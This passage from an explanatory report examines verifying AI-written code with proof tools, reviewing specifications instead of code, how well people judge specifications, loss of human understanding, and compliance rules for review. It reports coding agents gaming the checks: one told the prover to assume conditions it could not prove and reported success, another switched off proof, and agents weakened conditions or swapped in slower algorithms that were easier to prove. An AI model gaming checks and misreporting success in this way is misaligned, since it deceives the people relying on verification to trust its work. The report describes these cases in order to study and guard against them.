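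The two figures are far apart because a few enormous proofs contain most of the levels. One target in the cluster-management system has 894 of the 2,784 levels, and GPT-6 Sol reliably reached only level 23 of it. The model completed every target with fewer than 50 levels. The 52 out of 60 is probably the better guide for a change to an ordinary function, while the 35% is more realistic for the main theorem about an operating system or a cluster, where a person may still have to break the proof into manageable parts.

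Costs have also come down. GPT-6 Sol's attempts in the main experiment cost about $1.70 on average, and those of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model that did nearly as well, cost about 35 cents. Many of these attempts were at easy levels, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the older $52. But even $52 can be worth paying under the decision rule. At the invented online shop, serious defects cost an average of $500 per change. Suppose a change affects three functions, proving each costs $52, and the conditions cover half of the serious defects. The proofs then cost $156 and save $250, a net gain of $94, compared with $50 from reading the change. This calculation leaves out the cost of writing the conditions, which may well be higher than the cost of the proofs.

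These benchmarks leave out much of a programmer's work. Somebody else has usually written the specification and divided the system into functions that can be proved separately. VeruSAGE-Bench excludes some advanced features that its projects use for code that shares memory between processes. The tasks are also snapshots, so no agent has to keep a project's proofs working through a year of changes. Yang and colleagues say they have no evidence that models can turn a goal for a whole project into the right specification for each function. A reviewer does a small part of that work when they ask whether the invoices use the same threshold as the checkout.

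### Verified code in use

Companies have used SPARK for decades in aircraft, air traffic control and railway signalling, but until recently they needed specialists to do it. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of security software at the German company secunet, with 77,700 lines of Ada and SPARK. AI agents wrote nearly all of it. The collection includes encryption, secure web connections and a messaging client that runs without an ordinary operating system. GNATprove, SPARK's proof tool, proved 49,280 conditions.

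Philipp directed the agents and reviewed their specifications but wrote no code or proofs for them. One encryption method took about six hours, compared with about six weeks for a junior SPARK developer who had written a comparable version. That is a fortyfold reduction in time, or about twentyfold if review and preparing instructions for the agents are included. Because this is one comparison with one junior developer, it is better evidence that the reduction is large than of its exact size.

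Most of the collection has only the middle level of proof in the table above. GNATprove showed that this code can't overflow or read outside its memory, but not that it computes the right thing. In the code for SSH, a system for logging in to remote computers, an agent had swapped two fields in the encryption key calculation. Every proof passed and the connection seemed to start normally, but the first encrypted message failed in a test against OpenSSH, an independent program. Philipp had no condition covering the order of the fields, so the prover couldn't check it.

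The agents also tried to bypass the prover. When one couldn't prove some conditions, it told SPARK to assume them and reported success. Philipp noticed and forbade this. An agent then switched off proof for parts of the code. He couldn't ban that automatically, because code that handles network connections sometimes needs proof switched off. So a company has to check both what its agents have excluded from proof and the final result.

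Amazon uses proof differently for Cedar, the software it developed to decide who may do what in an application. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* lists Cedar among the production uses of Lean, but the engine that customers run is ordinary Rust. Amazon's engineers wrote a separate, simpler model of the engine, first in Dafny and later in Lean, and proved properties of the model. They run the model and the Rust engine on many random inputs and check that the answers agree. This keeps the production code fast and familiar. But as with the Lean copies of CPython, the proof covers only the model, and tests have to check that the production code matches it.

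### Proofs that break

The most common complaint about solver-based tools is that a harmless edit can make a proof fail. The tutorial on binary search gives an example with two equivalent definitions of a sorted list. The first says that each entry is no greater than any later entry, and the second that each entry is no greater than the next one. With the second, Verus stops at its resource limit because a fact about entries 1 and 2 leads the solver to one about entries 2 and 3, then 3 and 4, and so on without end. The tutorial recommends rewording the condition instead of adding proof steps.

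De Moura argues that this makes solvers a poor foundation for AI. He says a tool that only passes or fails a program gives a model nothing to learn from, while Lean shows what remains to be proved after each step. He has a point about reliability, since a solver update can also break old proofs. But the results so far don't support the claim that models can't learn from such tools. Verus and GNATprove report which condition failed, and GNATprove often adds an example of values that break it. In VeruSAGE-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a correct proof on the first attempt in only 3% of tasks, but it completed 81% by running Verus repeatedly.

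A broken proof also fails safely, because it blocks a correct change, which wastes time and money, but doesn't let a faulty one through. The danger is indirect, because an agent under pressure to get a change accepted may weaken a condition or assume it holds instead of proving it. Silva and colleagues' checker rejects any attempt that alters the running code, weakens a condition or adds an assumption, and a company would need a similar checker.

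Proofs also need upkeep over time, as the verification tool and the code change. Two of the eight systems in VeruSAGE-Bench no longer pass with any version of Verus that Silva and colleagues could build. A company can avoid this by keeping the old version of the tool, though it then misses later fixes, or by having agents repair the proofs after each update. Yang and colleagues doubt that many teams will pay tens or hundreds of dollars to reverify a function after every edit. Prices have fallen since their experiments, but the number of edits has risen.

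A solver can also be wrong. Lean's kernel checks every step of a proof, whereas Verus normally accepts Z3's answer that no counterexample exists without checking it, and Z3 has had dozens of bugs that could make it accept something false. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had agents extend Z3 to record its reasoning and had them build separate checkers for that reasoning. The checkers confirmed all 3,726 of the answers that Verus had relied on in 20 small Rust packages. These packages were the checkers themselves and the project's own examples, so the method still needs to be tested on large outside projects. It removes the need to trust the solver, but users must still trust Verus's first steps in translating the program.

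### Libraries, speed and existing code

Verus's standard library has only hundreds of lemmas, compared with hundreds of thousands in Lean's mathematics library. Models can fill many of the gaps by proving the lemmas they need. In the SeVerus experiments, GPT-6 Sol's proofs rarely repeated the original lemmas, but they generally contained more duplicated passages than the original proofs. The duplication doesn't make the proofs less valid, but it gives the next agent more to repair when something changes.

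Ordinary libraries are a harder obstacle, because most come without any conditions. A programmer who calls one from Verus or SPARK has to write down what the library is supposed to do and trust that it does. At secunet, this applies to the code that fetches random numbers from the operating system. GNATprove checks that the rest of the program uses that code correctly, but does not check the code itself.

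Verification needn't slow a program down. Verus and SPARK remove the conditions before the program runs, so a proved function can be as fast as an unproved one. Dafny programs, however, can become slower when they are translated into another language. *AxDafny* (2026) translates verified Dafny into Python and runs it on contest problems with time limits. It needed an extra layer of code to reduce the number of solutions that ran out of time.

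Agents may also choose slow methods because they are easier to prove correct. In the midpoint example, a function that always returned `lo` would satisfy the postcondition. The search would still find the right entry, but in a list of four billion it might take billions of steps instead of 32. *Vero*, which tested agents on whole Lean projects, reports five cases in which an agent replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler and slower one. In those cases the agents proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when they had to keep the original code. A proof won't reveal such a substitution unless speed is part of the specification, but an ordinary speed test will.

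The largest obstacle is that most existing software is written in languages such as Java, Python and C. A company that already uses Rust can add Verus conditions to one function at a time. Others would have to translate their code first, which used to be too expensive. De Moura thinks AI removes that barrier, and lean-zip is his main example. He expects developers to rebuild the software that other software depends on, such as encryption, databases and compilers, and to include proofs from the start.

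But translation can lose the original's meaning. The badly translated specifications in the vericoding benchmark were mostly for short, self-contained functions, and a second model had checked the translations. An old business program is longer, and often nobody has written down everything it is supposed to do. Differential tests like Amazon's for Cedar would expose many differences between the old and new versions. Someone would then have to decide, for each difference, whether the old behavior was a bug or something customers rely on.

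## Reviewing the specification instead of the code

A proof can show that code meets a specification, but a person still has to judge whether the specification describes the right program. Some engineers therefore propose that people review what the code is meant to do instead of reading the code. In Aviator's *I said code review was dead. Here’s what I got wrong*, Ankit Jain, whose company sells tools to teams that use coding agents, argues that a 500-line diff is the wrong place to decide whether a change belongs in the product, because somebody has already made that decision by the time the diff arrives. Giuliani (2026), in *Review the spec, not the code*, focuses on the number of pull requests, and guesses that a team that merged 30 in a day properly read two or three of them.

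People could review anything from a page of prose to a set of logical conditions:

| What people review | Who usually writes it | What the reviewer reads | How to check the code against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | An engineer or product manager, often with an agent | What to build, which parts to change and what to leave alone | A person or an AI reviewer compares the two |
| Acceptance criteria | Engineers and product managers, or an agent they direct | A list of required results, such as "an order of exactly 50 euros ships free" | Tests, or an AI reviewer that works through the list |
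| Formal specification | A specialist, or a model that translates ordinary language | Exact conditions on inputs and outputs | A proof for every input, or random tests |

Amazon's cloud business is pursuing the formal version of this approach, which *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* (Pant, 2026) describes as "humans own the specification, and machines own the code and proof".

Jain's company tried the middle version. A team spent two days writing and reviewing a detailed specification, and an agent then wrote about 6,000 lines of code from it. A second agent took six minutes to compare the code with the 65 acceptance criteria, and judged that it met 60, failed four and partly met one. Jain says reviewing the specification caught problems that would otherwise have meant redoing the work. But it may not have saved reading time, because at the pace Thoughtworks assumes, one engineer could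 have read all 6,000 lines in six hours. Jain doesn't report whether the second agent's judgments were right, or whether the code did anything the criteria didn't cover.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose an agent has to write a program that sorts a list of numbers, and a reviewer approves this specification:

for all positions i < j, output[i] ≤ output[j]

This specification requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list has no two entries in the wrong order. A proof assistant would accept a proof that this program meets the specification.

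Adding "and contains the same items" rules that program out, but the wording has to be exact. If the input is 3, 1, 3 and the output is 1, 3, both lists contain the same values, but the program has lost a number. The condition has to be that each value appears as often in the output as in the input.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, give a slightly harder example, a program that sorts every third entry of a list and leaves the others in place. Their specification has three conditions, and leaving out any one of them lets a wrong program through:

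- Without "the output contains the same items", the program could replace every third entry with zero.
- Without "the other entries stay where they were", it could sort the whole list.
- Without "every third entry is in order", it could return the list unchanged.

Even a complete description of a program's output doesn't specify the rest of its behavior. A sorting program could try every possible order until it found the right one. A list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 quintillion orders, so checking a billion a second could take 77 years. The program could also use up the computer's memory or send the list to a stranger. A specification can limit time, memory and communication, but only if somebody thinks to include those limits.

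Some requirements are hard to state as a rule for every input. A compressor that leaves files unchanged satisfies lean-zip's round-trip theorem. Requiring it to make every file smaller would be impossible to meet, because there are fewer short files than long ones, so no compressor can shorten them all and still restore each one. Tests can measure how well a compressor works on typical files.

### How often models get specifications wrong

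Models now write many specifications, so reviewers often have to judge specifications they didn't write. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had six models turn 581 programming-contest problems into Verus specifications. The researchers tested the specifications on valid and invalid inputs and on right and wrong answers, many of them from contestants' attempts to break each other's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 78% of the specifications right, and the other two commercial models got 51% and 58%.

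The paper illustrates four kinds of error with a program that finds the first position of a value in a sorted list and returns −1 if the value is missing. The errors differ in how much harm they do:

| Error | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too narrow | Every entry in the list must be different | The proof doesn't cover lists with repeated values |
| Precondition too wide | The list may be unsorted | A correct binary search fails, because it needs a sorted list |
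| Postcondition too strict | The answer can't be −1 | Correct code fails when the value is missing |
| Postcondition too loose | Any position of the value will do | Wrong code passes |

The two errors in the middle block correct code, so somebody is likely to notice them. The first and last are more dangerous because they can let faulty code through with a valid proof. GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications accepted all the valid inputs and right answers for 77% of the problems, but they also rejected all the invalid inputs and wrong answers for only 58%.

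Writing the specification was often harder for the model than writing the program. Among the problems where GPT-5.3-Codex got the specification wrong, the researchers could compare 187 with its ordinary programming, and it solved 153 of those in Python. This is a reason to review specifications, but it also means a company can't assume that an AI-written specification is more reliable than the code it is supposed to check.

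Newer models still make these mistakes. *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 300 problems in Lean. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 58% of the problems on the first attempt and 81% within four attempts. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task did better, at 66% and 84%. But many failures in such tests are harmless because an agent can see that the specification doesn't compile or fails a test, and try again.

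The errors that remain after the automatic checks matter more to a reviewer. Experts examined 100 specifications from the trained models that had passed the tests and satisfied AI judges, and confirmed 90 of them. All the errors were in the conditions on valid inputs. The researchers had also used models to produce the 300 test problems, and a human reviewer found mistakes in 21 of them. Attempts to prove the programs correct exposed one more that the reviewer had missed. A company that has the resources for both human review and proofs should use both, because they caught different errors.

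Specifications can also score low because they are hard to check. Yang, Li and colleagues required a model to prove that each specification accepted the right answers to a set of problems. In late 2025, the best model's specifications passed 28% of the time. Specifications written by human experts passed only 30% of the time, so the main obstacle was probably the model that wrote the proofs.

Some AI-written specifications are trivially true. *Spec-Harness* (2026) points out that a verifier for Java accepts `ensures true`, a postcondition that every result satisfies. In a less obvious example from the paper, a function should switch a letter's case and leave other characters alone. The model's postcondition required only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so a function that turned "a" into "Q" would pass.

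A commenter on the programming forum Lobsters, discussing *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes a similar trap in TLA+, a language for specifying systems. The model defines a request as valid if P or Q is true, then proves that a request is invalid if neither is true. That theorem only repeats the definition, so it doesn't show that P and Q are the right conditions. The only people the commenter had seen avoid this trap already knew TLA+.

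### How well people notice

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports an experiment with 86 Python programmers. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with a description and an AI-written postcondition, and judged whether the postcondition was correct. One function returned the values that two lists had in common, without repeats. A faulty postcondition for it looked plausible but failed when the first list contained a value twice.

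Participants correctly judged 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what they would get by guessing. They were equally confident about both. Suppose one specification in ten is wrong and reviewers do as well as these programmers. Out of 100 specifications, they would catch five of the ten wrong ones and reject 23 of the 90 correct ones. About five of the 72 they approved would still be wrong, so review would lower the error rate among approved specifications only from 10% to 7%.

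In this experiment, a postcondition counted as "incorrect" if it rejected a right answer. Running the function would expose many such errors without a human reader. Weak postconditions, which accept wrong answers, are the greater danger. Participants tended to rate postconditions that could detect more bugs as more complete, but the correlation was only 0.18, where 1 is perfect. Programmers who know what they want from their own software may do better than survey participants reading an unfamiliar function.

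### Testing a specification

The simplest way to test a specification is to check it against answers that somebody has already judged right or wrong. The online shop's specification should accept free shipping on an order of exactly 50 euros and reject a 5-euro shipping charge on the same order. The test must include wrong answers, because `ensures true` would pass a test made up only of right ones. *SpecRL* (2026) has a model invent plausible wrong answers, such as numbers that are off by one, and scores each specification by the share it rejects.

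Mutation testing works on specifications too, with the proof taking the place of the tests. *MutDafny* (2025) made 118,458 small changes to 794 Dafny programs, and on average the specifications caught 82% of the changes to a program. The researchers examined 284 of the changes that got through. In 77 cases they found a weakness in the specification and fixed it. Another 157 changes made no difference to what the program did, and the remaining 50 were unclear. Somebody therefore has to sort real gaps from false alarms. Even a result of 100% wouldn't prove a specification complete, because a specification can catch a broken program by rejecting one wrong answer while still accepting others.

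*Static coverage in deductive software verification* describes a related technique from Amazon that identifies lines of code the proof never relied on. Either the program can't reach those lines or the specification doesn't restrict what they do. A reviewer could read those lines and skip many of the others.

De Moura's shortcut of using a slow, simple program as the specification also helps reviewers. For sorting, the program could repeatedly remove the smallest remaining number and add it to the output. More people can read such a program than can read formal logic, and they can run it. Pant says Amazon now tests Cedar against its simpler model on about 100 million random inputs every night. By the 3/n rule, a night without a mismatch suggests that the model and the production code differ on fewer than about three in 100 million inputs generated the same way. The people in charge can concentrate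 on short rules about the model, for example that a policy forbidding access always overrides one permitting it.

A second model can translate a formal specification back into plain language. The developer fernanda announced a tool for this, claimcheck, in the newsletter post *New open tool*. It withholds the original requirement from the model, which might otherwise repeat it instead of translating the logic, and then compares the translation with the requirement. If an agent wrote `50 < total` for the shop, the translation would be "orders over 50 euros ship free", which doesn't match "orders of 50 euros or more". But the comparison is still an AI review. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications in the Verus-SpecGym study, it approved 49 of the 191 that tests had shown to be wrong.

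Two models can also formalise the same text separately. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) had one model write a specification from the entry requirements of 96 clinical trials and another write code from its own reading of them. Even when the same model did both jobs, the results agreed in only 59% of the cases Maji could compare. Some disagreement was built in, because one job required a literal reading and the other required inferring what doctors intended. In an earlier set-up, both sides received the same list of extracted facts, and the code passed at the first attempt in 50 of 52 cases. That was weak evidence of correctness, since any mistake in the list would have affected both sides. Disagreements between separate readings are more useful because they can show a person which sentences need a decision.

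All these tests require someone to know the right answer. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can determine whether a specification is correct, and that confirming this is now the main bottleneck.

### Changing requirements, long specifications and few readers

Much software has no stable statement of correct behavior. A company may learn what its checkout page should do by watching customers use it, and change its mind the next month. Written specifications also go out of date. DZone argues that this will happen for the same reason it happened to design documents, because somebody has to remember to update them. Formal specifications have this problem less, because a change that breaks one fails the check. Even a product that changes often has some lasting rules, such as that customers can't see each other's orders. A team can specify those and leave the page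 layout to other checks. O'Reilly adds that skipping the specification doesn't avoid the work, since somebody still has to decide whether each result is what the team wanted.

A full specification can be as long as the code. The blog Haskell for all criticizes an agent system's specification for spelling out start-up steps and variables in so much detail that it reads like a program. In a discussion of *The Coming Need for Formal Specification* (2025), a former specification writer warns that the specification is simpler than the code only for some problems. A file system is one example, because its code has to manage blocks on a disk, but users care only that they get back the bytes they stored. The specification loses this simplicity as a program exposes more behavior to its users.

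Few people read formal logic. Congdon, who favors formal verification, doubts that reviewing an AI-written specification is useful for someone who can't find holes in it. He quotes a TLA+ teacher's estimate that all the world's experts in that language would fit in a large school bus. De Moura answers that AI can explain specifications in plain language. But in Kaufman and Murali's experiment, explanations didn't improve programmers' judgments overall, and poor ones made them more confident than no explanation did. The specifications were in Python, which the participants already knew. Concrete examples look more promising, because a shop manager can say whether an order of exactly 50 euros should ship free without reading logic.

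### Proved parts that fail together

De Moura writes in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* that if each component is proved against a shared specification, their combination is "guaranteed correct by construction". A critic in the Lobsters discussion objects that one of the most common ways verified code fails in production is that each part meets its own specification, but together the parts break a rule for the whole system. The critic cites examples collected by the computer scientist Pamela Zave.

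Suppose the online shop has a delivery component that resends each payment request until it gets an answer. Its proof shows that every request arrives at least once. The payment component's proof shows that it charges the customer once for each request it receives. If an answer gets lost, the delivery component resends the request and the payment component charges the customer twice, even though both proofs are valid.

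The payment component works only if no request arrives twice. If its specification included that condition, a proof tool would reject the combination, because the delivery component can't guarantee it. Another commenter suggests that de Moura's "shared specification" may mean a specification for the whole system, which would give him a good answer to this example. But then, besides verifying each component, somebody has to state that a customer pays once per order and prove that the parts together ensure it. The critics are right that de Moura leaves out this work when he writes that one can verify each piece independently and know that the whole is sound. Agents also do this work badly, as the *Vero* tests on whole Lean projects showed.

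### Where this saves reading

The approach suits software whose purpose can be stated briefly and changes less often than its code, such as compression, encryption, file storage, access control and code that reads common file formats. It suits websites and most business applications less well, though a team can still specify a few rules about money and privacy.

How much reading this saves depends on how often the specification changes. Suppose agents change a compression library 200 times a year and edit 100 lines each time, so that reviewing every change means reading 20,000 lines. If a stable 60-line specification covers the library, a person can read those 60 lines once, plus any code that the proof leaves out. At the online shop, perhaps half of 200 such changes alter what the program should do, and each requires 50 lines of new or revised specification. People would then read 5,000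 lines a year instead of 20,000. They would save a smaller share of their time, because a line of specification takes more thought than most lines of code and someone also has to test the specification.

For ordinary business software, reviewing acceptance criteria before an agent starts is worthwhile even if people still have to read all the code, because changing a sentence takes less work than rebuilding a feature. It doesn't justify leaving the code unread, because the code may do things that nobody thought to mention in the criteria, and an AI reviewer that compares the two may not catch them. A team that wants to stop reading that code also needs tests the agent can't edit and a way to undo changes that cause failures.

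## Understanding, responsibility and legal duties to review

Tests, proofs and AI reviewers can find faults. When colleagues read each other's changes, they also learn how the program works, and one of them approves the change under their own name. Some industries have rules that depend on this kind of review. A company that stops reading code has to get these benefits another way or go without them.

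### A program that nobody fully understands

The Claude Code team has accepted part of this loss. InfoQ reports that, according to the team, nobody keeps a complete mental model of how the program's parts fit together. The pseudonymous commentator claudenews (2026) quotes the team as saying "we don't think anyone needs to" in *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head*, and takes this to mean that Claude can explain any part on request. The commentator objects that managing without a full picture most of the time doesn't mean never needing one.

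Taken literally, the claim also applies to older software. No single engineer could have known all of AT&T's 5ESS telephone switch, but several people had studied each inspected part. A more useful test is whether at least one person, and preferably two in case one leaves, understands each part well enough to repair it. If an agent writes a change and the engineer merges it unread, there may be nobody who understands it that well.

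Teams used to gain this knowledge as a side effect of review, according to Osmani, who co-wrote the team's account. In *Agentic Code Review* (2026), he recalls that a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it, so reviewers kept up and learned how the system fitted together. Wang and co-authors still count shared understanding as one of the two jobs of review. But they manage review by tracking approvals, comments, waiting time, reverts and incidents, none of which would reveal a loss of understanding until it had started to cause delays or failures.

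Geoffrey Litt, a design engineer at the software company Notion, accepts in *Understanding is the new bottleneck* (2026) that agents are getting better at checking their own work. But he thinks people still need to understand a program to take part in building it, because their ideas for the next version depend on knowing how the current one works. This is a good reason to learn a program's main concepts and design but a weaker reason to read every line, and Litt himself recommends other ways of learning.

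### Experiments on understanding

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested how well 35 students, academics and professional developers understood code they had just produced. Each participant wrote one short Java method alone and another with an AI chatbot, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted four or five faults in each method and, without prior warning, asked the participants to find them.

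| Code | Planted faults found | Estimated time per fault |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with the chatbot | 80% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

The chatbot saved about ten minutes of programming per task and added only half a minute to the search for faults. On these figures, the time saved outweighed the loss of understanding. But the methods were short, and participants searched them in the same session they produced them. Some participants expected the gap to widen in larger programs.

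The last row is closest to a colleague reviewing a change. Participants missed a third of the faults in code they hadn't seen before, even though it was short and they knew it contained faults. Directing the chatbot had given them an advantage over a newcomer, so an engineer who works closely with a model may be better placed to find its mistakes than a colleague who sees only the diff. But participants who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less, and ten people admitted in interviews that they had checked the generated code only superficially.

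People may understand their code less well when an agent edits it directly than when they use a chatbot. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a web game based on tic-tac-toe. One group used an agent. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so its users had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent's users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored much lower on questions about their own code.

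The students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did slightly better, apparently because they started from a more complete game. After the researchers adjusted for that head start, those who had used the agent did worse.

These results have limited relevance to companies because many of the questions tested recall of details that a working programmer can look up, such as which functions the code contained. The agent's users had no clear disadvantage when they were shown a piece of code and had to predict the effect of changing it, which is closer to maintenance work. Students who pasted in the task description or accepted edits automatically tended to understand less. These habits may have caused the poor understanding, or less motivated students may have been more likely both to work this way and to understand less.

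Oertel and colleagues also summarise other experiments, which have mixed results. Shen and Tamkin had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar Python library, and those with AI help did worse on a later quiz, especially if they had let the AI write the code. In a study with 15 participants, GitHub's Copilot improved people's performance on tasks in an existing program without improving their understanding of it. A study with 21 participants found no major difference in understanding between people who used AI and those who didn't. None of these experiments followed a team for a year as it maintained code written by an agent.

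### Repairing code that nobody has read

When a program fails, engineers traditionally find whoever wrote the faulty part and ask for help. Maestro's podcast episode *AI Fails Like We Do* (2026) describes how this stops working when the author listed in the records only prompted an agent and may know no more about the code than the colleague asking.

*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reports that some developers who can't understand a piece of code have an agent diagnose and repair it, then rely on existing tests to check the result. Only 53.9% rated this as effective. The tests are a weak safeguard because the original fault passed them, and a bad repair may too.

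Engineers may also get less practice. An InfoQ (2026) article on incident response describes a "Leftover Principle": when routine failures are automated away, people are left with the strange and difficult ones. Great Circle (2026) adds that engineers who rarely investigate a system by hand lose the ability to notice when something looks wrong. PagerDuty, which sells incident-response software, predicts that AI review will be better than human review on average but worse in the rare cases that cause emergencies. These opinions are plausible, and research on automation in other fields supports the concern about skill. However, none of the three sources offers measurements from software teams.

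A company can estimate how much it saves in emergencies by having engineers who understand its code. Suppose an outage at the invented online shop costs $2,000 an hour, and that someone who knows the code can repair it in one hour, while a stranger needs two. Having nobody who knows the code then costs the shop an extra $2,000 per outage. Reading 1,000 changes a year at $100 each costs $100,000, so faster repairs alone would justify the reading only if the shop had at least 50 such outages a year. If five engineers instead spent an hour a week studying the system together, that would cost $26,000 a year and pay for itself at 13 outages a year, provided it taught them enough to repair the code as quickly.

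So the need for understanding doesn't by itself justify reading every change, but a company that reads less should spend some of the saved time on learning the code. Holkeri (2026), in *Should humans still review all your code?*, passes on suggestions from a Thoughtworks retreat, including weekly discussions of a system's design and sessions in which several people work on the same code together. He doubts that anyone yet knows whether these can replace the gradual learning that comes from review. He also asks whether future models will be able to simplify code that today's models have made too complicated. A company that lets nobody learn its code is betting that they will.

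### Asking an AI to explain

An engineer can often ask an AI to explain unfamiliar code when she needs to understand it, and the explanation can take her straight to the relevant part of a large program. Litt has built a tool that explains the background to each change, then its purpose, and then goes through the code in an order that makes sense to a reader. He also has it quiz him.

Existing tests of the reply are discouraging but indirect. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, the agent summarised what it had done and displayed each edit for approval, yet its users understood their code less well. Those were routine summaries, not answers to an engineer's questions during a failure. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) cites research in which explanations from models that are now old covered most of the code but sometimes contained errors. Explanations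 also brought no overall improvement in Kaufman and Murali's experiment.

Even an accurate explanation of code may leave out what the engineer most needs to know. If the shop promised free postage on orders of 50 euros or more, its code should not charge postage on an order of exactly 50 euros. When it does, an AI can correctly explain that orders above 50 euros ship free without identifying the fault. To recognise it, the engineer or the AI has to know what the shop promised its customers. Teams can record the reasons behind the code alongside it, and an AI can retrieve them later, but it can't reliably reconstruct a decision that nobody wrote down.

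The Claude Code team's claim may be right, but nobody has shown that it is. A direct test would plant failures in a large program and measure how long engineers take to repair them correctly. It would compare engineers who had reviewed the program's recent changes with engineers who hadn't but could question an AI. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a review of 76 practitioner sources on the growing gap between software and developers' understanding of it, also calls for real-world tests of the proposed remedies. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) states that no study has traced which practices prevent the problem outside the classroom.

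### What makes reviewers accept an AI-written change

Many reviewers want evidence that a person understands an AI-written change before they spend time reviewing it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, 187 of whom had reviewed at least ten such changes. Respondents rated how likely they were to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed the automated checks. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

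| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests for existing behavior | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactoring | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that does several things at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Login and security | 8.4% | 5.4% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% |

The gap is widest for refactoring. Passing tests are limited evidence that a program's behavior hasn't changed, and reviewers seem to trust a colleague more than a model on this point. Hardly anyone would accept a change to security code without an explanation, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The effect of AI authorship is probably smaller than these gaps, because the question about AI-written changes always came second and asked specifically about an explanation from a human.

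Before starting a detailed review of an AI-written change, 66.5% of respondents wanted it to pass automated checks, 56.9% wanted a clear description, and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Vague AI-generated descriptions were the most common reason for putting off a review. If respondents suspected that a newcomer had submitted an agent's work with little effort, 55.6% would first ask the newcomer to show that they understood it.

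A good description used to be some evidence that the author understood the change, but a model can now write one in seconds. Reviewers therefore look for evidence that is harder to produce without understanding, such as a sensible answer to a question. Rahman and colleagues found that 82.4% gave great weight to how newcomers responded to feedback, but only 23.4% to an active GitHub profile.

The survey also suggests that AI is weakening review as a form of teaching. Of the 195 substantive answers about how communication had changed, 28% described a more direct, less educational tone when changes were AI-written. Reviewers explained that they would teach a person who had made an effort but only audit a model's output. Beginners who submit agents' work may therefore get less practice writing code and less teaching from reviewers.

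These are stated preferences, mostly from people the researchers found through public projects, and behavior can differ. Only a fifth of respondents said they would readily accept AI-written refactoring without an explanation, but some projects in Agarwal and colleagues' sample merged many refactoring changes by AI agents with no recorded human review.

### Owning a decision without reading the code

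The person who submitted a change and was responsible for it used to know its code, because they had usually written it. GitHub still expects that person to know the code, whereas the Claude Code team holds engineers responsible for what they merge without requiring anyone to have read every line.

People in other jobs regularly answer for work they haven't inspected. The head of a food factory decides which tests each batch must pass and can stop the production line, but she doesn't taste every jar. Someone responsible for a decision to ship code could work the same way. She would need to know what the change is for, what harm it could do, which checks it passed and how to undo it, and she would need the authority to refuse it. In its training material, Anthropic recommends a similar division of work, with people judging whether a change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is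 acceptable.

An engineer at the online shop could responsibly approve a new page layout on this basis if she can withdraw it within minutes. It would be much harder to justify approving an unread change to the refund code, where tests may miss a rare error that pays customers twice. Reading the code may be the only way to find out how much harm that change could do.

Without that knowledge and authority, the owner is only a person to blame. If a company asks one engineer to approve 70 changes a day and penalises her for delays, others can learn little about the code from her approval. Holkeri points out that in traditional review the reviewer also came to share responsibility for the author's approach. An AI reviewer can report a bug, but nobody stakes their reputation on its opinion of the design. A company that wants this shared responsibility therefore needs a second person to examine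 the design, even if neither person reads all the code.

### What rules and contracts require

People often cite legal and industry rules as a reason to expect human review to continue. Most of these rules require evidence that a company checked and approved a change, but let the company choose, to some extent, how to do so.

| Rule | What it requires | Can an automated reviewer satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
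| PCI DSS 4.0.1 (payment cards), requirement 6.2.3 | A review of custom software for security flaws before release | Yes, for the review; a separate requirement covers approval |
| SOC 2 (audits of service companies) | Controlled, tested and approved changes | Yes, if the company's own documented controls allow it |
| DO-178C (aircraft software), two most critical levels | An independent check of the code against its detailed requirements | Only if the company qualifies the tool or people verify its results |
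| IEC 62304 (medical software), two higher-risk classes | Documented verification of each unit of software | Possibly, if the manufacturer can justify the method |

PCI DSS is the security standard that card companies impose by contract on businesses that handle card payments. Its notes to requirement 6.2.3 allow manual review, automated review or a mixture. If a company chooses manual review, requirement 6.2.3.1 says the reviewer must be someone other than the author and know secure coding, and management must approve the result. It is doubtful that a programmer reviewing her own agent's code would qualify. Automated review doesn't have to meet these conditions, but the standard separately requires authorised parties to approve changes to live systems. The section on code review doesn't mention language models, so the company would still have to persuade its assessor that an AI reviewer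 meets the requirement.

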